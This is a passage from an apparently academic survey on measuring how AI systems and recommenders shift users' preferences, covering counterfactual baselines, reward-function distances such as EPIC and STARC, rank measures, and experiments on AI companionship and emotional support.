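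Two bots with the same history don't get exactly the same recommendations, so they will diverge even if they follow the same rule. The average absolute distance between bots would therefore be positive even if the rule made no difference. Hosseinmardi and colleagues avoid this by averaging signed differences and repeating the experiment for each history. But if a recommender made some people's viewing more partisan and others' less so, the average gap could be zero unless researchers separated the two groups.

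The pairing is also limited as a measure of preference change, because bots have no preferences. The experiment measures what someone would watch if they let YouTube choose after the first 60 videos. The control bot copies the history of a person who had been using YouTube with its recommendations, which may already have shaped what they wanted to watch. So although the result is evidence against the idea that the recommender pushes people towards more extreme videos than they choose themselves, it doesn't show what their preferences would have been without a recommender.

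Other audits use a statistical model as the counterfactual. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* compares the videos that TikTok recommended to bots with those a model predicts from views, likes and other measures of engagement. This comparison can show that popularity alone doesn't explain a political skew, but again it can't show whether anyone's opinions changed.

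Experiments with people can measure attitudes, but they can't observe the same person under both conditions from the same starting point. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, participants chose videos from recommendations that either mostly matched the perspective of the video they had just watched or were evenly balanced. After a single session, the recommendations had limited effects on participants' political attitudes.

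Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a much longer experiment, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people either to keep their usual feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X or to have a browser extension alter those feeds with one of five algorithms. Some of the algorithms promoted posts likely to bridge political divides, and one added news from a range of sources. On average, the new algorithms reduced an index of hostility between political camps by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale.

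Random assignment makes this good evidence that the feeds caused a change, and two of the five algorithms had significant effects on their own. But the average doesn't show how many people changed. Everyone's gap might have shrunk by 1.5 points, or one person in 20 might have moved by 30 points and the rest not at all. Some people might even have become considerably more hostile while a slightly larger number became less hostile. The average also combines warmer feelings towards the other party with cooler feelings towards participants' own, two changes that many people would judge differently.

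### When harm falls on a few people

The main argument for comparing individuals is that changes in opposite directions don't make up for each other. If an AI system turns one user against vaccines and persuades another to trust them, the second change does not make the first user's children any safer. The users in the swap could each complain that the system had reversed their views, and the company could not answer them by saying that the overall mix of views had not changed.

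But the average personal distance, like Wasserstein-1, can't distinguish moving everyone by 1 point on a 100-point scale from moving 1% of people by 100 points. To tell these cases apart, researchers need the share of people who moved by more than some threshold. The Makarov bounds put limits on this share for any threshold, as *High confidence inference on the probability an individual benefits from treatment* (2022) sets out. If everyone would have been at 0 without the AI, the bounds show that exactly 1% moved by more than 50 points in the second case and nobody did in the first.

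Real data are rarely so clear. If 1% of people are especially susceptible, each altered feed in Stray and colleagues' experiment reached only about 14 of them. Finding such people requires either a very large sample or a deliberate search, as in the study of YouTube. When Gauthier and colleagues split their sample by party, the algorithm appeared to affect mainly Republicans and independents, but they write that the sample was too small to test such differences reliably.

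### When the change is in society

Some changes are visible only across the population. If an AI system moves everyone in the five-position example to the centre, nobody moves more than two steps and 40% of people don't move at all. The average personal distance is below the minimum possible under policy A. Yet all disagreement disappears, and the average distance between two random people falls from 1.2 to 0. Someone concerned about diversity of opinion should report the average distance between people directly.

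A society can change even if each person's prospects stay the same. For example, everyone in a town might have an even chance of ending up supporting either of two parties. Under the baseline, people make up their minds independently, so each party gets about half of the support. Under the AI system, whichever party's posts happen to go viral first wins over the whole town, and both parties are equally likely to go viral first. Each person still has an even chance of supporting either party, so comparing the distributions person by person gives a distance of zero, even though the whole town now always supports the same party.

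Randomly assigning feeds within the town might not reveal this, because viral posts could also reach people in the control group through their friends. Researchers would have to assign feeds to whole towns and compare how support varied between them. Experiments on real platforms have a related weakness. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) points out that the posts participants see depend largely on people who still use the unmodified algorithm.

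Stray and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't estimate the effect of changing everyone's feed on a platform. They expect hostility would fall more than it did in their experiment, because less polarised users share less polarising posts and because creators would adapt to what the algorithm rewards. For the same reasons, an experiment that gives a harmful algorithm to a few thousand people could underestimate the algorithm's effect on a whole country.

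## Which preferences are counted, and on what scale?

To measure how far people or populations moved, researchers need a ground distance between two preference states. On a single political scale, this is the number of steps between them. But people have many preferences, and how researchers combine them can determine which of two AI systems appears to have had the larger effect.

Suppose one system raises everyone's interest in music by 3 points, and another raises everyone's interest in politics by 2. Written as (music, politics), the shifts are (3, 0) and (0, 2), so the first system has the larger effect. If the politics scale had twice as many points, the second shift would be (0, 4) and the ranking would reverse, even though everyone's preferences would be the same. Adding questions can also reverse the ranking. If a survey using the original scales asks about music once and about politics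 three times in slightly different words, the shifts become (3, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 2, 2), with Euclidean (straight-line) lengths of 3 and 3.46.

The ranking also depends on the norm, the rule that turns a list of shifts into one number. If one system shifts one of 100 preferences by 1 and another shifts all 100 by 0.15, their Euclidean distances are 1 and 1.5. Adding up the shifts gives 1 and 15, while taking the largest single shift gives 1 and 0.15. There is reason to use the sum if the concern is small changes adding up, or the maximum if it is one drastic change.

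Dividing each dimension by its standard deviation under the baseline makes the units irrelevant. When questions overlap, researchers can use factor analysis to combine answers that vary together into fewer underlying scores. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* reduces four wellbeing questionnaires this way to one score for emotional health and one for social health. Researchers using either method still have to choose a norm.

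### Same preferences, different numbers

Units are a bigger problem when the preference state is a utility function, which gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. Utilities have no natural zero or unit. The utilities $u$ and $2u+3$ give the same ranking of options and, if people judge gambles by their average utility, the same ranking of gambles over those options.

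Suppose that under the baseline, a person's utilities for news, sport, film and music are 0, 1, 2 and 3. If a model fitted to data from the AI system gives 3, 5, 7 and 9, the preferences are the same, but the Euclidean distance from the baseline is 9.3. If the AI system had reversed the person's preferences, to 3, 2, 1 and 0, the distance would be only 4.5.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduces EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), a distance that avoids this problem. It compares reward functions $R(s,a,s')$, which score a move from situation $s$ to situation $s'$ through action $a$.

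The first step removes differences that can't affect which course of action is best. These include "potential shaping", which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to each reward. Here $\Phi$ gives every situation a number, and $\gamma$, which is below 1, discounts later rewards. Shaping pays a bonus for entering a situation and takes it back on leaving, so over an endless sequence the extra terms add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting point. For each situation $x$, EPIC calculates $m(x)$, the average reward for a random action in $x$ that leads to a random next situation. It then replaces each reward with

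$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') - m(s) + \gamma\,m(s') - \gamma\,\bar{m},$$

where $\bar{m}$ is the average of $m$ over random situations. Any bonus attached to $s$ or $s'$ now appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels.

The second step is to calculate the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted reward functions and convert it into the Pearson distance, $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. The distance ranges from 0 for perfectly correlated rewards to 1 for opposite ones. It does not depend on the scale of the rewards, because multiplying them all by a positive number does not change the correlation.

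For a simple list of options, EPIC's first step only subtracts the average from each set of utilities, so EPIC gives the Pearson distance between the two sets. The table shows this distance for five changes in the preferences of the person above, along with the Euclidean distance and the number of pairs of options whose order reverses.

| Change | News, sport, film, music | Euclidean | Pearson | Reversed pairs |
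|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, but written as $2u+3$ | 3, 5, 7, 9 | 9.3 | 0 | 0 of 6 |
| Every preference fades to a tenth | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 3.4 | 0 | 0 of 6 |
| Music becomes an obsession | 0, 1, 2, 10 | 7.0 | 0.25 | 0 of 6 |
| News overtakes sport | 1, 0, 2, 3 | 1.4 | 0.32 | 1 of 6 |
| Complete reversal | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 4.5 | 1 | 6 of 6 |

Normalising discards the overall strength of preferences, as the second row shows. If an AI companion left someone caring a tenth as much about everything, the EPIC distance would be zero. Choice data might not reveal the change either. In the conditional logit, doubling all utilities has the same effect as doubling the predictability parameter $\beta$. Either would raise the share of the time that the user picks music over politics from 73% to 88%. To tell whether people care more or merely choose more consistently, researchers need other evidence, such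 as ratings.

Normalising also magnifies tiny changes in the preferences of people who are almost indifferent. If someone's utilities for two options change from 0 and 0.01 to 0.01 and 0, the Pearson distance is 1, the maximum.

### Which situations count, and which norm

EPIC also requires a "coverage distribution", which sets how much each situation counts towards the correlation. Suppose the person's utility for news rises from 0 to 3 and nothing else changes. The distance is 0.66 if all four options count equally, but 0.18 if news makes up 1% of the coverage and the other three share the rest equally. Gleave and colleagues found in tests that EPIC gave similar results for a range of coverage distributions, and they recommend covering all plausible situations. But with wide coverage, *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out, EPIC evaluates learned rewards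 outside the data they were trained on, where they are inaccurate. If preferences were inferred from clicks, the distance would depend on guesses about items the user never saw.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, propose a family of distances with stronger guarantees. Calculating one takes three steps:

1. Put each reward function in a standard form. This removes shaping, as in EPIC, and also any transfer of reward between the possible results of an action that leaves the action's expected reward unchanged.
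2. Divide the result by its size, according to some norm.
3. Measure the distance between the two normalised functions.

A STARC distance is zero exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. It also puts upper and lower limits on the worst-case *regret*, the loss under one reward function when a system optimises the other. A small distance between a person's induced and counterfactual preferences would mean that a policy that suits the induced ones suits the counterfactual ones almost as well. This makes a STARC distance easier to interpret than a distance between two vectors.

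Skalse and colleagues compared 223 measures on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small simulated environments. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a STARC distance with the same Euclidean norms. Replacing those norms with sums of absolute values raised STARC's correlation to 0.873. Combining EPIC's standard form with norms based on the largest entry lowered the correlation to 0.052. So normalising solves the problem of units, but with a poor choice of norm, a distance can still barely track regret.

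Noise can also distort the measured distance. In a simulated robotics task, the STARC distance between a reward function and a shaped copy of itself should have been zero, but the estimate from samples was 0.90. The estimate for the function's exact opposite was 1.71. The estimates correctly placed the shaped copy closer than the opposite, but someone who saw only the 0.90 would conclude that the function and its shaped copy differed substantially.

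### Comparing rankings

Researchers who don't trust the numbers at all can compare the order in which people rank options. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the number of pairs. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use a version called tau-b, which allows for ties, to compare a person's rankings with those implied by a reward function:

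$$\tau_b = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}.$$

Here $P$ pairs are in the same order and $Q$ in opposite orders, while $X_0$ and $Y_0$ are the numbers of pairs tied in only one of the two rankings. The result is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. If a person who would have ranked three options A, B, C becomes indifferent between B and C, tau-b is $2/\sqrt{6}$, or 0.82. If the person becomes indifferent among all three, the formula divides zero by zero, so tau-b can't measure a complete loss of preference.

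Rankings also don't show how large the gaps between options are, which is why the obsession with music reverses no pairs in the table. A swap between someone's two favourite options counts the same as a swap between their two least favourite, although the first will usually affect their life more.

Asking people to rank gambles recovers some of this information. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a safe drive is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A gamble with a 90% chance of a safe drive and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected value of 4, so it ranks above staying parked. If a person came to see a crash as ten times as bad, the three outcomes would keep their order, but the gamble's expected value would fall to −41, below staying parked.

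### From momentary wants to values

Whatever the scale, the result depends on which preferences researchers measure. Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into four layers. Momentary wants concern comfort, pleasure or relief. Goals concern outcomes, and people often keep a goal while changing how they pursue it. Identity includes long-term commitments and people's views about which of their motives should govern their actions. Values, such as security, achievement and benevolence, are more abstract and last longer.

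The experiment with relationship-seeking AI systems shows how much the result can depend on which layer is measured. It randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to more or less relationship-seeking versions of a language model for four weeks. On a 100-point scale, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. At the end of the month, however, people who had talked to those versions wanted future AI companionship 5.8 points more, and the gap in how sad people felt when conversations ended had grown. People rated the relationship-seeking versions no more helpful, and there was no discernible difference in emotional or social health.

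A study would therefore find a fading effect if it tracked only how much people liked the AI, and a lasting one if it tracked what they wanted from AI in future. The two measures also moved in opposite directions within some individuals. Over the month, about 23% of participants became sadder at the end of conversations while liking the AI less. The paper estimates that one more person followed this pattern for every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

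### Should deeper preferences count for more?

There are good reasons to give changes in values more weight than changes in momentary wants. Values influence choices in many areas of life, so one change can have many consequences. They also change slowly, so a shift may last for years, whereas hunger or tiredness can alter what people want within hours. Many people would also say that their values reflect who they are better than their momentary wants do.

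How much to weight values relative to wants is a value judgement. Suppose one system shifts people's wants by 2 standard deviations and leaves their values alone, while another shifts wants by 0.5 and values by 0.3. If wants and values count equally, the total is 2 for the first system and 0.8 for the second. If values count more than five times as much as wants, the second system has the larger total. No measurement can show whether that weight is too high. Whether values should count more than wants at all is also open to dispute, because a strong new craving for gambling can ruin someone whose values haven't changed.

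Asking people for their own weights still leaves a choice about which weights to use. An AI system may have changed what they consider important, so their weights may differ between the AI condition and the baseline. Using the baseline weights is again a judgement about whose view should count, because it treats the counterfactual person as the authority.

Economists and statisticians face the same difficulty when they combine figures on health, income and education into one index. Saisana and Tarantola (2002) write that choosing and weighting the components requires judgement and can draw political challenges. They recommend making these judgements transparent, testing how sensitive the result is to them, and using the index alongside its components. For preference distances, this could mean publishing the shift in each layer and the weight at which the ranking of two systems reverses (five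 in the example above).

### What people say and what they do

Preferences inferred from statements can differ greatly from preferences inferred from behaviour. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Leqi and colleagues (2026) studied 530 people from 52 countries who, in a 2023 study, had written a few sentences about how they wanted AI to behave. By 2025, the share who used language models every day had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%, and the share who had never used one had fallen from 19.4% to 2.1%. Yet when participants saw their old statements, 92.0% agreed that these still reflected their preferences.

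So a distance based on use would show a large change in two years, while one based on stated preferences would show very little. Neither would measure the effect of AI, because there was no comparison group, and use could have risen because the models improved. The 92% may also overstate stability, since people who see their own words have a reason to agree with them. When given the chance, 46.8% edited their statements. The average edit changed 121 characters, which Kirk and colleagues consider small, but character counts are a poor guide to meaning, since adding the word "not" takes only four, including the space. They also used a language model to extract specific preferences from the statements, and then grouped similar ones. Of these groups, only the desire for personalised guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42.2% to 49.8%.

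The same people also talked to four language models side by side without knowing which was which. Their ratings and the prices they said they would pay gave the same favourite 72.3% of the time. Explicit preferences matched behaviour, such as which model people wrote to first and how much they wrote, only 30–39% of the time, compared with about 25% expected by chance. Even two explicit measures taken minutes apart can conflict. Kirk and colleagues converted each person's ratings into a ranking and compared it with the ranking that person had given directly, and Kendall's tau averaged 0.57. Ignoring ties, that means about one pair in five was in the opposite order, even though there was no real change of preference. An AI-induced shift of that size would be hard to tell from noise in one person's answers.

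Behaviour can't replace statements, because the same act can have different causes. At the end of the relationship-seeking experiment, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to their AI, and 44% did. The goodbye rate did not differ significantly overall between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. But 15.8% of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions.

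Some preference changes don't affect behaviour until circumstances change. Someone whose ranking goes from A, B, C to A, C, B will keep choosing A as long as it is available.

Questionnaires can pick up such changes. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) list established questionnaires for values, attachment and wellbeing, and warn that people may act differently when they know researchers are studying their conversations. A model can estimate these traits from what people write, which avoids repeated surveys, but without careful validation the estimates are only weak approximations.

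### Preferences and the beliefs beneath them

People can also change their choices because they have learned something. Suppose someone wants a supportive listener, and gives support a value of 1 and its absence a value of 0. They think the probability of being supportive is 0.7 for a human stranger and 0.4 for an AI, so they prefer the human. After a good conversation with an AI, they raise the second probability to 0.8 and prefer the AI. If the preference state contains the values of the two listeners, the AI's value has risen by 0.4, but if it contains only the values of support and its absence, the state is unchanged.

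Carroll and colleagues' 2024 definition of influence counts changes in belief as well as changes in preference, because its cognitive state includes beliefs. Kanwal and Tran model beliefs separately and propose a different rule for them, that the AI system should not increase factual errors in beliefs that shape preferences. If a measure left beliefs out, a system could change people's choices by lying to them and still have a preference distance of zero. But counting every change in belief as a shift would penalise a system for telling people the truth.

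In two of the experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, participants' beliefs and choices changed by very different amounts. They first recalled a recent emotional experience, rated how supportive they expected an AI and a human to be, and said which they would rather talk to. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text conversation with an AI (GPT-4o in one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 in the other) or another participant. The final analysis included 529 people who talked to an AI and 415 who talked to a human.

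After the conversation, 70.1% of the AI group said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of the human group. This gap of almost 25 points is the effect of talking to an AI instead of a human. Most of it came from the human group. By the paper's counts, 67.7% of the AI group and 62.2% of the human group had chosen the AI before the conversation, so the share choosing AI rose by about 2 points in the AI group and fell by about 17 in the human group. This comparison is rough because the first question offered "another participant" instead of a stranger. The AI group's choices hardly changed, but its rating of how supportive an AI is rose by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, a large effect (0.91 standard deviations).

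Ratings of the conversations depended on what people had wanted beforehand. Among people who had chosen the AI, those who got it were 1.22 points more satisfied on a seven-point scale than those who got a human. People who had wanted a human but got the AI did not rate its empathy significantly higher than other people rated a human's empathy. But a language model scored the AI's messages as equally empathetic whether or not people had chosen the AI. Satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of the quality of what a system provides.

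The month-long trial, with 981 people in the final analysis, measured how daily conversations with ChatGPT affected whether participants would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI, a human or both.

| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
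| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

After adjusting for initial preferences, the odds of choosing AI at the end were 3.03 times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group, and 2.25 times as high in the open-ended group. The odds of choosing a human were 0.56 times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group, but did not differ significantly between the open-ended and non-personal groups. Greater willingness to confide in an AI and less willingness to confide in people are therefore separate dimensions, which a single scale from "human" to "AI" would not distinguish.

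More than 60% of the 2,539 people who enrolled dropped out or were excluded, which could bias the comparison if the reasons differed between groups. The answers are also self-reported, and people might not act on them.

The size of the change also depends on which scenarios are counted. Participants answered the same questions about seven situations, including casual conversation, asking for information and entertainment, but the paper concentrates on personal issues. If the personal group's answers about the other six had stayed the same, averaging over all seven would reduce its 11.6-point rise in choosing AI for personal issues to 1.7 points.

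## How far can the result be trusted when the model of human change is wrong?

A reported preference distance depends on a series of estimates, and an error in any of them affects all the later steps. Researchers first use a choice model to infer people's preferences from their observed choices. They then estimate what people preferred before the AI system influenced them, simulate how those preferences would have developed under the baseline policy, and calculate the distance.

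### Where errors enter

Choices depend on what people could choose from. Suppose a feed contains three political items for every musical one. A user who likes both equally and clicks at random will pick politics 75% of the time. If researchers wrongly assume the feed was balanced, they will infer from a conditional logit with $\beta = 1$ that the user values politics more than music by $\log 3$, or about 1.1. The same error can occur if the feed was balanced but the user only noticed the items at the top. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a shopper who can't judge the cheaper of two packages on its merits appears to value flashy packaging. In the worst case, the error moves the inferred preference strongly towards the opposite of what the person wants.

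Even with the correct choice model, clicks may not identify users' preferences. If every user prefers music to politics by 1, 73% of clicks go to music. The share is also 73% if half are indifferent and half prefer music by 3.2. The Wasserstein-1 distance between these two populations is 1.6, but one click per user can't distinguish them. More clicks would help if preferences stayed the same, but they may change after every click. Carroll and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that several beliefs about a user's preferences can fit the same choices. They found that this did not cause problems in their simulation, where they restricted the shape of the distributions their model could infer.

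People's initial preferences are difficult to work out if a platform has been influencing them for years. Carroll and colleagues train one neural network to infer initial preferences from later choices, and another to simulate what would have followed under a different policy. The first network recovers only the preferences and not the rest of the user's internal state, such as what they expect from future feeds. The second is trained to reconstruct what users did under the old policy, with no real counterfactuals to learn from, so its predictions for a new policy may be worse.

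Counterfactual predictions become less accurate as the baseline gets further from anything in the data. In the simulation, half of the 10,000 recorded trajectories came from a policy that showed the random recommender's feed 80% of the time. About 11% of those trajectories ($0.8^{10}$) contain only that feed, so the dataset includes roughly 540 complete examples of the baseline. Even so, the counterfactual predictions were somewhat less accurate than the others. A real platform may never have shown anyone a random feed, and its logs contain no data on how people develop without the platform.

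### When the choice model is wrong

Some errors in the choice model do much less harm than others. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines when a reward function inferred from someone's behaviour still ranks all policies correctly, given unlimited data. In the Boltzmann-rational model, which extends the conditional logit to actions with later consequences, the ranking is still correct if the assumed value of $\beta$ is wrong, even if the true value varies with the person's preferences. With any other error in the model, a correct ranking isn't guaranteed.

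Carroll and colleagues tested their method with a wrong choice model of this relatively harmless kind. They changed how $\beta$ varied across the circle of preferences, and the method still predicted users' next preferences about as well as a calculation using the true dynamics. Larger errors in $\beta$ made the predictions worse. The test gives little reassurance about other errors, such as a wrong assumption about which items users noticed.

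They also found that a more accurate choice model predicted new choices better, so researchers can compare candidate models without seeing anyone's preferences. But this comparison can't distinguish models that predict the same choices. For example, someone who tends to pick what they like most makes the same choices as someone with the opposite preferences who tends to pick what they like least.

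Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a pessimistic and an optimistic conclusion. They prove that when people choose from a continuous range of actions, an arbitrarily small error in the model can cause a very large error in the inferred preferences. The proof relies on an unlucky coincidence. Suppose people with almost no interest in politics are extremely likely to click on one particular political post. If the post is obscure enough, a model that misses this quirk is almost perfect overall. But if the dataset happens to consist of clicks on that post, researchers will conclude that these people love politics.

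The optimistic result rules out such quirks by assuming that the probabilities of choices are strongly log-concave in the preference parameters. Roughly, this means that an option that loses appeal as a parameter rises can't regain it as the parameter rises further. The expected squared error in the inferred parameters $\tilde\theta$ is then at most proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true choice probabilities $\pi^*$ and the assumed ones $\tilde\pi$:

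$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\leq\; \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\right].$$

The constant $c$ measures how well the choices distinguish between different preferences. For a choice between music and politics with $\beta = 1$, it can be no larger than $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of picking the favourite. If nobody picks their favourite more than 73% of the time, a divergence of 0.001 limits the typical error in the preference gap to about 0.1. If some people might pick their favourite 99% of the time, the limit is 0.45. People with strong preferences nearly always make the same choice, which makes their preferences harder to measure. The bound is therefore weakest for the people an AI system may have changed most.

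Hong and colleagues also tested the relationship with data from 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before reaching the pad. As the researchers moved their assumed model closer to how people played, they estimated more accurately where players were trying to land. Small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the estimate.

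Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object that this analysis measures error as the distance between parameters, which can be tiny even when two people have opposite preferences. They use a STARC distance instead, and show that no continuous choice model guarantees a small error when behaviour deviates slightly from the model. This is because people with opposite preferences behave almost identically if both are nearly indifferent. With $\beta = 1$, someone who prefers music by 0.01 picks it 50.25% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference picks it 49.75% of the time. Telling them apart reliably would take more than 100,000 choices.

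Assumptions about how people value the future are just as fragile. Suppose someone discounts later rewards by 0.95 per step. Potential shaping with the same discount adds $0.95\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to each reward. This has no effect on the person's behaviour, so researchers can't detect it from that behaviour. But if the researchers assume a discount of 0.949, the added term includes a bonus of $0.001\,\Phi(s')$ for reaching situation $s'$. If $\Phi(s')$ is a million, the bonus is 1,000, which could outweigh everything else the person cares about. Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the discount, however small, can put the inferred reward function about half the maximum STARC distance from the true one. They suggest that restricting the possible reward functions could prevent this, and in the example, limiting the size of $\Phi$ would.

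Simulated users in Carroll and colleagues' study respond only to the items in front of them, so the choice model has no discount factor. Real users sometimes plan ahead, for instance by clicking on a cooking video to get more recipes in their feed. Mistaking one kind of behaviour for another can make inferences about preferences less accurate. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that assuming the wrong kind of irrationality harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did. A person's choices can still be informative if researchers know that the person considers only the near future.

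The effect on a preference distance also depends on whether the error is the same under both policies. If the true $\beta$ is 2 and researchers assume 1, they will double every preference gap, and so the Euclidean distance, but the ranking of two AI systems by distance will not change. If researchers instead overlook that the AI system's feed has three political items for every musical one, while the baseline's feed is balanced, they will report a shift of 1.1 in users whose preferences haven't changed.

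### Two theories, one set of data

Researchers also need a theory of how preferences develop, or enough data to learn one. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, turned three effects from psychology into equations. In the *mere-exposure* effect, people come to like what they see often, so the preference state $u_t$ moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the latest item $v_t$. In *hedonic adaptation*, people return to a personal baseline $\bar u$ whatever they see:

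$$u_{t+1} = u_t + \alpha(v_t - u_t) \qquad\text{or}\qquad u_{t+1} = u_t + \alpha(\bar u - u_t).$$

Suppose a user's interest in sport starts at 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a recommender shows only sport ($v_t = 1$). With $\alpha = 0.1$, mere exposure raises the user's interest to 0.90 after 20 steps. Hedonic adaptation with a personal baseline of 1 produces the same trajectory, so data from this recommender cannot distinguish the two theories. But if the baseline policy shows no sport ($v_t = 0$), mere exposure predicts that interest would have fallen to 0.02, while hedonic adaptation predicts that it would still have risen to 0.90. The recommender's effect is therefore 0.88 under mere exposure and zero under hedonic adaptation.

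The third effect, *operant conditioning*, moves people towards content that is better than they expected and away from content that is worse. In simulations with a recommender that always shows the item with the highest predicted score, users like the item more and more until their expectations catch up. A slight disappointment then starts a decline in their preference, which continues until almost none is left, and the cycle begins again. The measured distance would depend on when in the cycle researchers measured it.

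Experiments support more than one of these effects. Curmei and colleagues cite an experiment in which each additional exposure to an unfamiliar product design raised its attractiveness by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, and another in which people's enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 within its first minute. They don't claim that their equations fit real recommender data, but companies could test their predictions that ratings will stay fairly constant under mere exposure and oscillate under operant conditioning.

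They also criticise Carroll and colleagues for simulating users who adopt preferences they expect to be easy to satisfy, without discussing whether this theory applies to recommender systems. Carroll and colleagues use the theory only to generate test data. Their method learns the dynamics from users' choices instead of assuming them, which is an advantage if the data include varied policies. In the example with sport, a neural network would have the same ambiguity as a researcher with two equations. Giving a small, randomly chosen group of users the baseline feed would resolve it.

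### How errors grow over time

If the measure of difference is a metric, the triangle inequality limits the effect of modelling errors on the result. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the true path laws under the baseline and the AI system, and $\hat P$ and $\hat Q$ the estimated ones. Going from $\hat P$ to $\hat Q$ directly can't be longer than going through $P$ and $Q$, and the same holds in reverse, so

$$\left|D(\hat P,\hat Q) - D(P,Q)\right| \;\leq\; D(\hat P,P) + D(\hat Q,Q).$$

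If the estimated distance is 0.7 and each estimated path law is within 0.1 of the true one, the true distance is between 0.5 and 0.9. The error can be much smaller than 0.2. For example, a model that places everyone 5 points too far to the right under both policies still gives the correct Wasserstein-1 distance.

Measures that are not metrics lack this protection. If a model gives a rare view a probability of 0 instead of 0.001, the total variation error is only 0.001. But the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the modelled baseline becomes infinite if anyone holds that view under the AI system.

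The triangle inequality is useful only if the estimated path laws are close to the true ones, and small errors at each step can add up. Suppose that, for any history, the model's distribution over the next preference state is within a total variation of $\varepsilon$ of the truth. One can then pair real people with modelled ones so that a pair with the same history has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of separating at the next step. The probability that they separate within $T$ steps is at most

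$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^T \;\leq\; T\varepsilon,$$

and this also limits the total variation between the path laws. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the simpler limit, $T\varepsilon$, reaches 1 after 50 steps and rules nothing out. The more exact one is 0.64, but the errors in the two path laws could add up to 1.27. Since total variation can't exceed 1, the estimated distance could still be completely wrong. Keeping the combined error below 0.1 over 50 steps would require $\varepsilon$ to be no more than about 0.001.

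Errors are most serious when people do things to which the model assigns zero probability. If people have a 2% chance of doing such a thing at each step, 64% of them will have done it at least once after 50 steps. Errors in the probabilities of common events are less serious. If the model assigns a probability of 52% to something that happens 50% of the time, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is only 0.0008 per step. By the chain rule, this adds up to 0.04 over 50 steps, and Pinsker's inequality then limits total variation to 0.14. Researchers can check the size of these errors only for histories that appear in their data.

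For Wasserstein-1, the growth of errors depends on how sensitive people's next preferences are to their present ones. Assume that the next state depends only on the present one, and that two people whose preferences differ by $d$ will differ by at most $Ld$ on average after the next step, if one pairs the outcomes as closely as possible. If the model adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, the error in the snapshot at step $T$ is at most

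$$\varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{T-1}) = \varepsilon\,\frac{L^T - 1}{L - 1}.$$

The table shows how many times larger than $\varepsilon$ this limit is. For $L = 1$, the sum is simply $T$.

| Sensitivity $L$ | After 10 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 |
| 1.1 | 16 | 1,164 |

With an error of 0.1 points per step on a 100-point scale, the upper limit on the total error after 50 steps is 1 point for $L = 0.9$ but 116 points for $L = 1.1$, more than the whole scale.

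Mere exposure with $\alpha = 0.1$ gives $L = 0.9$ if everyone sees the same content, because all users move towards the same item. With a personalised recommender, two users who like sport and cooking almost equally might instead drift apart, because a slight difference in their preferences can give them completely different feeds. In the model of biased assimilation that Dean and Morgenstern study, people can move apart even if they see the same items. Long simulations are therefore more reliable for baselines that treat everyone alike than for personalised systems. If the AI system is already in use, researchers can observe how people behave under it and need to simulate only the baseline.

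### Why identical groups are never at distance zero

Distances estimated from samples would be biased upward even if the model were perfect. Suppose 50% of people hold an opinion under both policies, and researchers ask 100 people under each policy. Over many repetitions, the difference between the two sample shares averages zero. Total variation is the absolute value of that difference, so it averages 0.056 even though the true distance is zero.

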